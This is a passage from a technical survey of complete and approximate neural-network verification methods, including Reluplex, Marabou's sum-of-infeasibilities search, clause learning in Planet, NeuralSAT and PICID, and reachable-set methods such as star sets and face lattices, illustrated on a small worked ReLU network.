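### Bound tightening and conflict analysis

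The two bound-tightening rules apply interval arithmetic to the tableau's equations. Pivoting can make almost any variable basic, so the rules can propagate bounds backwards from the output to the hidden neurons as well as forwards.

On the worked network, this removes every split. Since z1 is at most 2, h1 is at most 2, so h2 = y − h1 is at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. An inactive neuron outputs 0, so neuron 2 must be active. The same argument shows that neuron 1 is active. With both phases fixed, y = 2·x1 and the Failure rule applies.

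Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and tightened bounds across all the equations once every few thousand pivots. On ACAS Xu, they found that after they split about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, tightening often fixed the rest.

Tightening can also push a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, which is a contradiction. The solver then undoes its most recent split and tries the other phase. Conflict analysis can let it undo several splits at once. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction that already followed from the fifth. Splits six, seven and eight did not contribute to it, so the solver can undo all three without trying their other phases.

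An optional shortcut handles neurons that are almost certainly in one phase. For example, if the lower bound on z is −0.001, the solver can treat the neuron as active and search only for solutions with z ≥ 0. Any solution it finds is valid, but finding none does not prove the property, because there could still be a solution with z just below zero.

### Why the procedure is sound and terminates

When Reluplex returns SAT, its solution satisfies the original equations, bounds and ReLU constraints. No rule changes which values satisfy the equations. Pivoting only rearranges them, and updates change variables' values in a way that keeps the equations true. The bounds only get tighter, so values that satisfy the final bounds also satisfy the original ones. The ReluSuccess rule checks that the ReLU constraints hold.

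For UNSAT, the proof shows that the search never discards a true solution. A derived bound cannot exclude one, because the bound follows from the equations. After a split, the solution remains in the case that matches the sign of its z, or in both cases if z is zero. The Failure rule cannot end a case that contains a true solution. In that solution, the basic variable that is now out of bounds lies within its bounds, so at least one variable in its equation must have room to move towards the solution. Therefore, if every case ends in UNSAT, no true solution exists.

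Katz and colleagues show completeness by splitting every neuron at the start. Each case is then an ordinary linear problem, which simplex is certain to finish if it chooses its pivots by a suitable rule, such as Bland's. Splitting late also terminates, because each neuron allows only a fixed number of repairs before a split and there are finitely many neurons. Between repairs, simplex takes finitely many steps to either bring all variables within their bounds or fail.

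These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the implementation uses floating-point numbers. Exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can need millions of pivots. Every 5,000 pivots, the program measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds the tableau from the original equations if the error is more than 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

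### The case for splitting late

Katz and colleagues argue that the solver can handle many ReLUs without splitting, either by repairing them or by fixing their phases through bounds, and should need to split only on the rest.

Their ACAS Xu results fit this argument. For each property, they recorded the deepest nesting of splits, averaged over the tested networks. These averages ranged from 21 to 69, in networks with 300 ReLUs. They also ran eight simple satisfiable queries on several existing solvers. The commercial optimiser Gurobi quickly solved the three that needed no splits and timed out after four hours on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight.

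This comparison cannot show how much of Reluplex's advantage comes from splitting late, because Reluplex also tightens bounds in ways specific to ReLU. The argument also assumes that repairs make progress, but they don't on the worked network.

### Replacing repairs with a measure of total error

The first version of Marabou, in 2019, reimplemented the Reluplex procedure with its own simplex engine. Its main loop still consisted of pivots, repairs and late splits.

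Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, changed that loop. They point out that a repair can take the solver outside the linear relaxation, and simplex then undoes the repair as it brings the solver back. This can repeat until a split breaks the cycle. Their method, DeepSoI, stays inside the triangle relaxation. It measures how far each ReLU constraint is from being satisfied and tries to reduce the total.

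For one neuron the error is

E = min(h − z, h)

The term h − z is zero if the neuron behaves as active, and h is zero if it behaves as inactive. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle, so E is zero exactly when h = ReLU(z). The sum of infeasibilities is the sum of E over all neurons. If it reaches zero, the solver has a real counterexample.

The minimum in the formula makes this sum non-linear, so an LP solver cannot minimise it directly. DeepSoI therefore picks one of the two terms for each neuron, which gives a linear function, and minimises that over the relaxation. On the worked network with y ≥ 2.5, there are four such functions:

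| Terms chosen | Function | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| both active | y − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| 1 active, 2 inactive | y − z1 | 0.5 |
| 1 inactive, 2 active | y − z2 | 0.5 |
| both inactive | y | 2.5 |

None reaches zero, so the query is unsatisfiable. The minimum of 0.5 is the same excess that Reluplex's repairs kept moving between the two neurons. For the query y ≥ 1.5, the function for two active neurons reaches zero, for example at the input (0.75, 0), so a single linear program finds a counterexample.

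A large network has too many combinations to check, so DeepSoI searches them at random. It switches the term of one randomly chosen neuron and solves the new linear program. If the minimum stays the same or falls, DeepSoI keeps the change. If the minimum rises from c to c′, DeepSoI keeps the change with probability exp(−β(c′ − c)), which lets the search escape from combinations that are only locally best. In the experiments β was 10, so an increase of 0.1 had a 37 per cent chance of acceptance. After two rejections the solver stopped searching and split a neuron.

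DeepSoI also uses the search to help choose which neuron to split. Each time it tries switching a neuron's term, it records how much the minimum changes and updates that neuron's running average. It then splits the neuron with the largest average, since fixing that one should help most in finding a counterexample or ruling one out. Near the top of the search tree, where these averages are still unreliable, it uses a fixed order instead.

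Given unlimited time, the random search would find a counterexample if one exists, but nobody has proved how long this takes. Proofs that a property holds still depend mostly on splitting.

Wu and colleagues tested the changes on 990 instances, with one processor thread and an hour for each:

| Configuration | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| Linear programs and splitting, without DeepSoI | 463 |
| The same with DeepSoI | 711 |
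| DeepSoI with its own splitting rule | 730 |
| Gurobi as a mixed-integer solver | 673 |

All the configurations began with the same bounds, and the first two used the same splitting rule, so the increase from 463 to 711 is good evidence that DeepSoI itself helps. But the baseline was not Reluplex, so the table does not measure how much DeepSoI improves on repairing ReLUs. DeepSoI also used Gurobi to solve its linear programs in these tests, instead of Marabou's own simplex engine.

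The same experiments included ERAN, a verifier that computes bounds layer by layer and uses Gurobi to solve what those bounds leave undecided. At short running times, ERAN had solved more instances than any DeepSoI configuration, but DeepSoI overtook it after about 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that on easy instances, splitting straight away may be better than spending time searching each case first.

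### Marabou 2.0

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the next major version, in which DeepSoI became the default. The paper reports that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure. Marabou can still use simplex to solve the linear programs, or users with a licence can choose Gurobi, which can be faster. A separate mode passes the whole problem to Gurobi after preprocessing.

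The simplex engine also handles splits differently. In the original procedure, making a neuron active adds the equation h = z, and adding an equation means recomputing the tableau. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by introducing a variable for the difference at the start:

s = h − z, with s ≥ 0

To make the neuron active, the solver sets the upper bound of s to 0, which forces h = z. To make it inactive, the solver sets the upper bound of h to 0, and z then cannot be positive because s cannot be negative. Either phase needs only a new bound on an existing variable, and the solver undoes the split by restoring the old bound. Wu and colleagues measured that this more than halved the simplex engine's running time. It also saves memory because the solver no longer stores a copy of the tableau at every split.

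Before solving a case, Marabou 2.0 computes bounds for the whole network, using DeepPoly by default. It recomputes them after every split and uses the tighter bounds immediately. Much of the work of fixing ReLU phases has therefore moved from the tableau to bound propagation.

Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 instances, using one processor core and no external solver. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 instances and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. The two versions differ in many components, so the comparison does not measure DeepSoI's contribution separately.

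### Learning from failed cases

Reluplex uses conflict analysis only to decide how many splits to undo. Unlike modern SAT solvers, it does not learn new clauses from failures. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) adds clause learning to Marabou. The SAT solver CaDiCaL directs the search over ReLU phases, and Marabou checks whether the linear constraints can still hold.

PICID finds the reason for a failure by examining the proof that the case is infeasible. With the difference variables s1 and s2, the worked network's equation for y becomes

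y = 2·x1 + s1 + s2

If both neurons are active, the upper bounds of s1 and s2 are 0, so y is at most 2 and the query y ≥ 2.5 fails. The proof uses the bound on x1, which is part of the query, and the two bounds that came from splits. PICID therefore learns the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 2 is inactive". If the solver had already split 20 other neurons whose bounds do not appear in this equation, the clause would leave them out and so rule out this pair of phases whatever the phases of the other 20.

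Bounds in a proof may come from earlier deductions, so PICID traces these bounds back to the splits they depend on. To keep the clauses short, it first removes deductions the proof does not need, using a method from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). Isac and colleagues mainly aimed to produce proofs that an independent program can check.

On four sets of benchmarks, PICID solved unsatisfiable queries 2.3 to 5 times as fast on average as the version of Marabou that produces the same kind of proof. The results on satisfiable queries were mixed. On one set of image classifiers, PICID solved 25 satisfiable queries and Marabou solved 36. Learned clauses remove parts of the search space that contain no counterexample, which helps most when the solver has to rule out the whole space.

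NeuralSAT, which also learns clauses, solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries in the same experiments, while PICID solved 137. Isac and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's better result to fast approximate bounds, which PICID omits because they are hard to prove in detail.

Elsaleh and colleagues keep learned clauses from one query to the next. This is sound when the new query uses the same network and its input and output sets lie inside the old ones. The clause that PICID learns for y ≥ 2.5, for example, still holds for y ≥ 3 or for a smaller input square, but not for y ≥ 1.5. Such sequences of queries are common, as when a verifier tests one radius after another to find how far an image can change before its label changes. Clauses from a larger radius remain valid for every smaller one. Reusing clauses in Marabou made three tasks of this kind up to 1.9 times as fast.

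### Simplex and parallel hardware

Simplex is largely serial, which is an objection to building a verifier on it. Each pivot depends on the equations that the previous pivot produced, so a long run of pivots cannot be divided among many processors. Bound propagation, by contrast, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) performs very quickly and for many cases at once.

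Marabou's development is consistent with this objection. When Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI in 2022, they left out α,β-CROWN and other leading tools, mainly because those tools run on GPUs and their prototype does not. In 2024, Marabou still did not support GPUs, and its developers planned to add support only for the part that computes bounds for the whole network. Marabou nevertheless came second overall in the 2023 competition and scored highest among the verifiers that did not use a GPU.

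Marabou can solve a query in parallel by dividing it into independent parts and giving each to a different processor core. By default, it divides the input set when the network has at most ten inputs and splits ReLUs otherwise.

With 16 cores, PICID solved 155 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 137 without parallel solving. However, on the unsatisfiable queries that every tested configuration solved, it was only 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast on average across the four sets. Those queries are probably among the easier ones, which benefit least from dividing the work. The cores also do not share learned clauses, so one may repeat work another has already done.

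## Planet and NeuralSAT: Boolean search joined to linear programming

Boolean search over linear constraints is older than the verifiers for ReLU networks. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, checked a network with three hidden neurons that estimated the position of a robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. The neurons used the logistic function, a smooth curve, which Pulina and Tacchella enclosed in a row of boxes. This turned the network into a Boolean combination of linear constraints, which an existing solver called HySAT could search. If HySAT found a violation that the real network did not reproduce, their tool NeVer narrowed the boxes and tried again. NeVer proved that the output stays within ±0.575 metres and found a real violation of ±0.55. Narrower boxes were more precise but took longer to check.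 One check took 0.13 seconds with boxes 0.5 wide, 30 seconds at 0.05, and about 27 hours at 0.005.

A ReLU consists of two straight lines, so a single Boolean variable can record which one applies, and boxes are not needed. Planet, which Ehlers published in 2017, uses a SAT solver to assign these variables and linear programming to check the assignments. NeuralSAT, from 2023, keeps this design but replaces most of the components.

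### How Planet works

Planet starts by computing bounds for every neuron, one layer at a time, as Bunel and colleagues describe. It first gets rough bounds from interval arithmetic, then builds a linear program from the layers it has already processed and uses it to minimise and maximise the input of each neuron in the next layer. The improved bounds define the triangles for that layer. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so Planet solves about 600 linear programs before the search begins.

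The search then repeats these steps:

1. Unit propagation sets every phase that the learned clauses force.
2. The LP solver looks for a point that satisfies the query. It imposes the phases chosen so far and uses the triangle relaxation for all other neurons.
3. If there is no such point, Planet finds a set of chosen phases that cannot hold together and learns a clause that forbids it. The SAT solver backtracks far enough to satisfy the clause.
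4. If there is a point, Planet infers any phases that now follow from the bounds, and the SAT solver chooses a phase for another neuron. If every neuron already has a phase, the linear program contained no triangles and the point is a real counterexample.

The search ends with UNSAT when the clauses contradict each other. A learned clause never excludes a real counterexample, because the relaxation includes every possible behaviour of the network. The search must end because each clause rules out at least one of finitely many phase patterns.

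This is the run on the worked network with the query y ≥ 2.5, if the SAT solver first tries each neuron as inactive:

| Phases imposed | Largest y in the relaxation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | The search continues |
| 1 inactive | 2 | Planet learns "neuron 1 is active" |
| 1 active | 3 | The search continues |
| 1 active, 2 inactive | 2 | Planet learns "neuron 2 is active" |
| both active | 2 | No choice is left, so the answer is UNSAT |

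Making neuron 1 inactive settles that half of the search, because the triangle limits h2 to 2. Without bound tightening, Reluplex allowed h2 to be 2.5, so it had to split neuron 2 there as well. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's in general.

The same paper points out that Planet has no heuristic for deciding which neurons to split first, and no heuristic search for a counterexample that would let it stop early. On the query y ≥ 1.5, for example, the first linear program might return the input (1, 0). Running the network on that input would give an output of 2 and settle the query, but Planet continues until every neuron's phase is fixed. With neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, y equals x1 − x2, and the LP solver can return (1, −1) as a counterexample.

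### Finding a short clause

When a linear program is infeasible, the simplest valid clause forbids the whole combination of phases chosen so far. This clause is almost useless because it rules out only the current branch. A clause that includes only the phases causing the contradiction is more useful because it also rules out other branches with those phases.

Planet looks for these phases by elastic filtering, a technique from linear programming. Each chosen phase gets a slack variable s ≥ 0 that measures how far the solution violates it:

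inactive: h ≤ 0 becomes h ≤ s
active: h ≤ z becomes h ≤ z + s

The LP solver minimises the total slack. Planet then makes every phase with positive slack strict again by fixing its slack at zero, and solves the program again. Once the program has no solution, the phases that Planet has made strict are enough to cause the contradiction, and the clause includes only those.

Suppose that on the query y ≥ 2.5 the SAT solver had first made neuron 2 active and then neuron 1 inactive. The linear program has no solution, and the long clause would be "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is inactive". With the slack variables, the triangle keeps h2 at or below 2, so h1 must be at least 0.5 and the smallest total slack is 0.5, all of it on neuron 1. Once Planet makes neuron 1's inactive phase strict, there is no solution whichever phase neuron 2 is in, so the clause shortens to "neuron 1 is active".

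Each round makes at least one more phase strict, so 20 phases can take about 20 linear programs. The set is not always the smallest possible. *DeepCDCL* (2024), which adds clause learning to Marabou, also uses elastic filtering and tries to speed it up with a form of binary search. It runs the filtering in a separate thread and keeps the clauses in a shared pool for several solvers to use.

Planet can also infer a neuron's phase without first reaching a contradiction. In the worked network, x1 is between 0.5 and 1, x2 is between −1 and 1, and both neurons are unstable. If neuron 1 is inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so x2 is at most −0.5 and z2 = x1 − x2 is at least 1. Neuron 2 must then be active, so the SAT solver does not need to try its inactive phase.

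### NeuralSAT and DPLL(T)

NeuralSAT follows DPLL(T), the standard design for SMT solvers. DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, is the basic Boolean search, and the T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic, which a separate solver handles. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) combines this design with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), in which the solver traces a contradiction back to its causes.

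The solver records why it set each phase in an implication graph. Duong and colleagues give an example with five neurons and four clauses:

- neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 2 is active
- neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 3 is active, or neuron 5 is active
- neuron 2 is inactive or neuron 4 is active
- neuron 3 is inactive or neuron 4 is inactive

Neuron 5 became inactive at the third decision, and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. Unit propagation then makes neurons 2, 4 and 3 active, which violates the last clause. Conflict analysis starts from that clause and replaces each propagated phase with the reason for it. Neuron 3 was active because neuron 1 was active and neuron 5 was inactive. Neuron 4 was active because neuron 2 was, and neuron 2 was active because neuron 1 was. This leaves a new clause, "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active".

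The solver now returns to the third decision and discards the fourth, fifth and sixth, even though the fourth and fifth had nothing to do with the conflict. Neuron 5 is still inactive, so the new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive.

NeuralSAT's theory solver differs more from Planet's. For each partial assignment it works as follows:

1. An LP solver checks whether the constraints from the decided phases can hold together. It leaves out the ReLU constraints of undecided neurons altogether.
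2. If they can, the LP solver tightens the bounds on the network's inputs.
3. Bound propagation computes bounds for all neurons and for the output. If the output bounds exclude the query, the assignment fails.
4. If they do not, NeuralSAT sets the phase of every undecided neuron that the new bounds keep on one side of zero.

NeuralSAT's published algorithm still solves linear programs in every round. Bound propagation replaces only Planet's larger program, which includes a triangle for every undecided neuron. It often gives looser bounds, so a proof may need more splits, but each check is much faster. On the worked network, the two methods give the same bounds, and NeuralSAT can follow the same five steps as Planet.

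Step 4 tests every undecided variable in each round, which SMT researchers have generally considered inefficient. Duong and colleagues found that this testing added only about 4 per cent to the running time on average.

NeuralSAT also restarts its search after 300 branches or 50 seconds, discarding its decisions and using a different order of splits. It keeps the learned clauses, which remain true whatever the order of splits. In the experiments, it could restart up to three times.

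NeuralSAT uses two shortcuts to bypass the Boolean search on easier instances. It first tries to find a counterexample by random sampling, then by following the network's gradient. On small problems such as ACAS Xu, it divides the input set into smaller regions. Good results on ACAS Xu are therefore weak evidence that clause learning is effective.

### Planet and NeuralSAT, part by part

| Part | Planet | NeuralSAT |
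|---|---|---|
| Boolean variables | One per ReLU phase | One per ReLU phase |
| Check of a partial assignment | One LP over the relaxed network | Smaller LPs, then bound propagation |
| Source of learned clauses | Elastic filtering of a failed LP | Conflict analysis on the implication graph |
| Inferred phases | From bounds | From bounds, for every undecided neuron |
| Choice of the next neuron | No heuristic specific to networks | Estimates how much each split would tighten the output bounds |
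| Early search for counterexamples | None | Random and gradient-based attacks |

Planet's search depends on clauses from failed linear programs, so it is inaccurate for Duong and colleagues to say that Planet, like Reluplex, gave up clause learning by handling splits inside the theory solver. *A Unified View* describes conflict analysis in both tools.

Planet's clause learning is more thorough than NeuralSAT's in one respect. Conflict analysis works well when the contradiction comes from a violated clause, as in the example with five neurons. When it comes from bound propagation, there is no violated clause to start from, so the solver has to work out which phases the bound depended on. Planet does this for linear programs by elastic filtering, but NeuralSAT's published algorithm has no comparable step. PICID, the clause-learning version of Marabou, identifies the phases from the proof of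 infeasibility, and Isac and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that had to call an LP solver repeatedly.

### Stable neurons and parallel search

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends NeuralSAT into a tool called VeriStable. VeriStable does more than NeuralSAT to detect neurons that can have only one phase in the current branch, even if they are unstable over the whole input set. In the example with x1 between 0.5 and 1, neuron 2 is unstable at first but becomes stable once neuron 1 is inactive.

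Bound propagation misses many such cases in deep networks. VeriStable therefore writes the current branch as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1, with one such variable for each undecided phase. It uses this program to tighten the bounds of selected neurons. It starts with neurons whose lower or upper bound is close to zero, since they need the least tightening to become stable. In the main experiments, VeriStable tried 64 neurons at a time. If the optimiser can't finish, the search continues with the bounds it has.

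VeriStable also explores many branches at once instead of one at a time. When it splits a neuron, it adds both cases to a list, and each round it processes a batch from that list (4,000 branches in the main experiments), so it never needs to backtrack. It pools the clauses from all the failed branches only after each round, so a clause from one branch cannot help another in the same batch. This makes the clauses less useful when most of the search fits into a few batches.

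The VeriStable team measured each change's contribution on 51 instances from digit classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The team had removed every instance that α,β-CROWN or another leading verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 200 seconds.

| Configuration | Solved, out of 51 | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 |
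| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| With all three | 48 | 330 |

Stabilisation adds only 2 instances by itself but 24 when the search is parallel, probably because it narrows the search tree, so each batch covers a larger share of it. Most stabilisation happened early in the search, where fixing a phase removes the most later splits. All six configurations learn clauses, so the table does not measure the value of clause learning.

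### Can a learned clause prune much?

Clause learning let SAT solvers handle industrial problems with very large numbers of variables. It could also help network verifiers, which can otherwise prove the same fact many times. If a verifier without clause learning finds a contradiction between two neurons only after ten unrelated splits, it may have to find that contradiction again in each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches.

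A learned clause prevents this only if it leaves out most of the decisions. Ehlers reports that Planet's learned clauses were long on a difficult query about an MNIST classifier. A clause with 16 phases forces the remaining phase only after the search has contradicted the other 15, which will happen in few other branches.

A larger version of the worked network shows why some clauses are long. It adds the outputs of 30 separate copies, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum is 60, but the triangle relaxation gives 90. To refute an output of 60.5 or more, a branch has to lower the relaxed bound by more than 29.5. In one copy, fixing one neuron as inactive lowers the bound by 1, fixing both as inactive lowers it by 3, and fixing both as active lowers it by 1. Each fixed phase therefore lowers the bound by at most 1.5 on average, so every clause that comes directly from a failed relaxation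 includes at least 20 of the 60 neurons. Conflict analysis can combine these clauses into shorter ones, but only after the search has found the long ones.

Robustness queries on trained classifiers may well behave similarly, since their output bound also adds up small errors from many unstable neurons. Clauses that follow from the inputs alone can be much shorter. For instance, on the input set with x1 between 0.5 and 1, "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is active" holds regardless of the query's condition on y.

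Duong and colleagues argue for pruning by calculating that a learned clause of 16 phases, the average on their largest network of 62,464 neurons, can exclude 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns of phases. That is only one in 65,536 of the 2⁶²⁴⁶⁴ possible patterns, and a verifier that learns no clauses excludes just as many whenever it closes a branch after 16 splits. A learned clause therefore prunes something new only if it has fewer phases than the branch that produced it had decisions. For example, a clause of 16 phases learned after 100 decisions could prune a great deal elsewhere.

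Learned clauses also help less when the verifier has a good rule for choosing splits. If it first splits the neurons that most affect the bound, it makes few irrelevant decisions for a clause to leave out. NeuralSAT and the leading branch-and-bound tools use such a rule.

### Experiments on clause learning

The 2023 paper on NeuralSAT includes an experiment on clause learning and restarts, but it switches off only the restarts. On 60 difficult instances with an 1,800-second limit, NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Restarts also reduced the median number of decisions by 9 per cent. Duong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the clauses kept after each restart, and argue that restarting without them would amount to running the verifier again with a different random seed.

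They did not test that alternative, and it could explain much of the gain. The order of splits can change the size of a search tree enormously, so a few restarts may be enough to find a better order. Testing a version that restarts but deletes its clauses would separate the two effects.

Their comparison with other tools also leaves open whether clause learning helps NeuralSAT. They cite NeuralSAT's success on large networks where Marabou failed as evidence that it does, but the two tools also compute bounds differently, and NeuralSAT can use a GPU. α,β-CROWN solved all of the same 60 instances without learning any clauses, even though the selection had excluded instances that it could solve within 20 seconds. So these instances did not require clause learning, though it may still have helped NeuralSAT.

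PICID and the version of Marabou it was compared with use the same underlying solver, so the comparison is closer to a controlled test. PICID's speed-up on unsatisfiable queries is the best evidence so far that clause learning helps within a single query. However, the speed-up is not an exact measure of clause learning's effect, because PICID also changed how the solver chooses splits, by combining Marabou's rule with one from SAT solving that favours variables in recent conflicts.

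Elsaleh and colleagues' work on reusing clauses between queries isolates the effect of clauses more cleanly, because it leaves Marabou's search in place and adds a SAT solver that holds the clauses from earlier queries. After bound propagation at each node, the SAT solver checks the current phases against these clauses. It closes the branch if they conflict and sets any phase that the clauses force. The resulting speed-up is modest and reflects only clauses inherited from earlier queries. Clauses that the verifier learns and uses within the same query could have a larger or smaller effect.

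## Reachable sets: following polytopes, star sets and zonotopes through the layers

Planet and NeuralSAT assign phases first and then check whether any input fits them. Reachability methods instead pass the whole input set through the network, splitting it only where a neuron's value before activation can be either positive or negative. The resulting reachable set contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. The property holds if this set lies inside the set of permitted outputs.

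Exact methods compute the reachable set itself and are complete. Faster methods enclose it in a simpler shape, which makes them sound but incomplete.

### Cutting and flattening

An affine map turns a polytope into another polytope. A ReLU can split a polytope in two along the plane z = 0, where z is the neuron's input. The ReLU leaves the part where z ≥ 0 unchanged and flattens the other part onto the plane by setting z to zero. Both parts are still polytopes, so an exact method can continue with each of them separately. If the whole polytope lies on one side of the plane, the ReLU doesn't split it.

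On the worked network, the first layer maps the input square to a diamond in the (z1, z2) plane, with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Neuron 1 cuts the diamond along z1 = 0. The right half stays, and the left half collapses onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). Neuron 2 then cuts both pieces along z2 = 0 and flattens their lower parts onto that line. This leaves a triangle, two segments and the point (0, 0).

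These four pieces correspond to the four triangles of the input square, and the last layer maps their union onto [0, 2], the true range of y.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that a ReLU network always maps a finite union of polytopes to another finite union of polytopes. The formula in their theorem omits a step from their derivation, which sets the negative inputs of inactive neurons to zero, but the result holds once that step is restored. Their method, known as ExactReach, processes one layer at a time and tries every pattern of active and inactive neurons on every incoming polytope. Most patterns yield an empty set. One of their examples had three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, which allow 2⁴⁹ patterns, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. The output set had 1,250 polytopes and took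 21 minutes to compute. Because the pieces are independent, using four processor cores reduced this to 12 minutes.

Affine maps are the slow part of this method. A polytope described by a list of inequalities is easy to cut, but mapping it through a weight matrix generally requires its corners, and converting between the two descriptions can take an enormous amount of computation. A box in 50 dimensions has 100 faces and about 10¹⁵ corners. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tried the polytope method on ACAS Xu in *NNV*, and it timed out on most of the networks.

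### Star sets

A star set avoids the conversion by keeping the inequalities apart from the position of the set. Liu and colleagues define it as all points

x = c + α1·v1 + ... + αm·vm, with Cα ≤ d

The vector c is the centre and v1 to vm are the basis vectors. The coefficients α can take any values that satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d.

The verifier can map, cut and flatten a star set without computing its corners. An affine map changes c to Wc + b and each basis vector v to Wv, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. To cut the set, the verifier writes the neuron's input as an affine function of α and adds one inequality requiring it to be at least zero or at most zero. To flatten a part, it sets one coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.

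For the worked network, the starting star has its centre at the origin, basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients α1 and α2 between −1 and 1, so the coefficients equal the inputs x1 and x2. The first layer changes the basis vectors to (1, 1) and (1, −1). If neuron 1 is active, the star gains the constraint α1 + α2 ≥ 0. If it is inactive, the constraint is α1 + α2 ≤ 0 and the basis vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1). If both neurons are active, the last layer gives y = 2·α1, and the constraints describe the right-hand triangle of the input square.

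Most of the remaining work is finding which neurons cut which stars. Finding the exact range of a neuron's input takes two linear programs, one for each end, so a layer of 50 neurons could need 100 per star. NNV, Tran and colleagues' tool, first estimates the range from separate limits on each coefficient. If the estimated range stays on one side of zero, NNV needs no linear program for that neuron. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star sets were on average over 70 times as fast as the earlier polytope method on ACAS Xu.

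The same steps work for any activation function made of straight pieces, with one case per piece, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) develops this approach. For convolutional networks, NNV uses ImageStars, in which the centre and basis vectors are whole images. The number of coefficients depends on how many ways the image may vary and can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

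### NNV's approximate mode

Exact propagation can double the number of stars at every unstable neuron. NNV's approximate mode keeps a single star. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) explains that this mode gives each unstable neuron's output a new coefficient and restricts it with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. A hundred unstable neurons add a hundred coefficients, whereas exact propagation can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ stars. On the worked network, the single star gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, 3.

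If the approximate star touches the forbidden outputs, NNV runs the network on random inputs to look for a real counterexample, and returns "unknown" if it finds none. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a third mode, the relaxed star, in which the user sets how much looser the result may be than the approximate star. A value of zero gives the approximate star.

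The third ACAS Xu property holds on 42 of the 45 networks. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, the exact mode correctly determined whether the property holds on all 45, and the approximate mode proved it on 29. It usually makes sense to try the approximate mode first, since it is much faster and its proofs are just as valid.

### Face lattices

Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, return to polytopes with explicit corners but avoid converting them. They store each polytope as a face lattice, which records its corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, and how these are contained in one another.

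The verifier can then test for a cut without solving a linear program. It evaluates the neuron's input at every corner, and the neuron cuts the polytope only if some values are positive and others negative. Each edge whose ends have opposite signs gets a new corner where the value is zero. The new faces contain each other in the same way as the old faces they came from, so the verifier can build the lattices of both halves directly.

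In the worked network, z1 is 2, 0, 0 and −2 at the corners of the square, so neuron 1 cuts the square along the diagonal joining the two corners where z1 is 0. In the half that contains (1, 1), z2 is 0 at that corner, 2 at (1, −1) and −2 at (−1, 1). Because z2 changes sign along the edge between the last two corners, neuron 2 cuts that edge and creates a new corner at (0, 0).

Yang and colleagues make all these cuts in the input space. They store each piece of the input set with the affine function that maps it to the current layer, and use that function to translate a neuron's boundary back into a plane through the piece. Flattening changes only the affine function. The polytopes stay five-dimensional even though an ACAS Xu layer has 50 neurons.

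This works well with five inputs, where a box has 32 corners and 243 faces of all dimensions, counting the box itself. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image can vary, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that face lattices become complicated in high dimensions. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses a later encoding that records only which corners lie on which of the largest faces. This encoding takes less memory but still stores every corner.

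### Moving from one region to its neighbour

A layer-by-layer method has no complete result for any input until it reaches the last layer. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, instead work out one linear region completely, then move to the regions next to it:

1. Run the network on one input and record every neuron's phase.
2. Derive the region's inequalities and affine function from these phases.
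3. Remove the inequalities that do not form a face of the region. This can take one linear program per inequality, although a quick test with a bounding box sometimes removes 90 per cent of the redundant ones.
4. Cross each remaining face to find the phases of the neighbouring region, and add that region to the list if it is new.

Crossing a face changes the phase of the neuron whose boundary forms it, and may also change the phases of neurons in later layers. Suppose the worked network had a second layer with a neuron whose only input was h1. While neuron 1 is active, this later neuron has the same boundary, z1 = 0. When neuron 1 becomes inactive, the later neuron's input becomes zero throughout the new region. Vincent and Schwager prove that only neurons whose boundary coincides with the crossed face, or whose input is zero throughout the region, can need a new phase. Their algorithm therefore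 recalculates only those neurons' phases.

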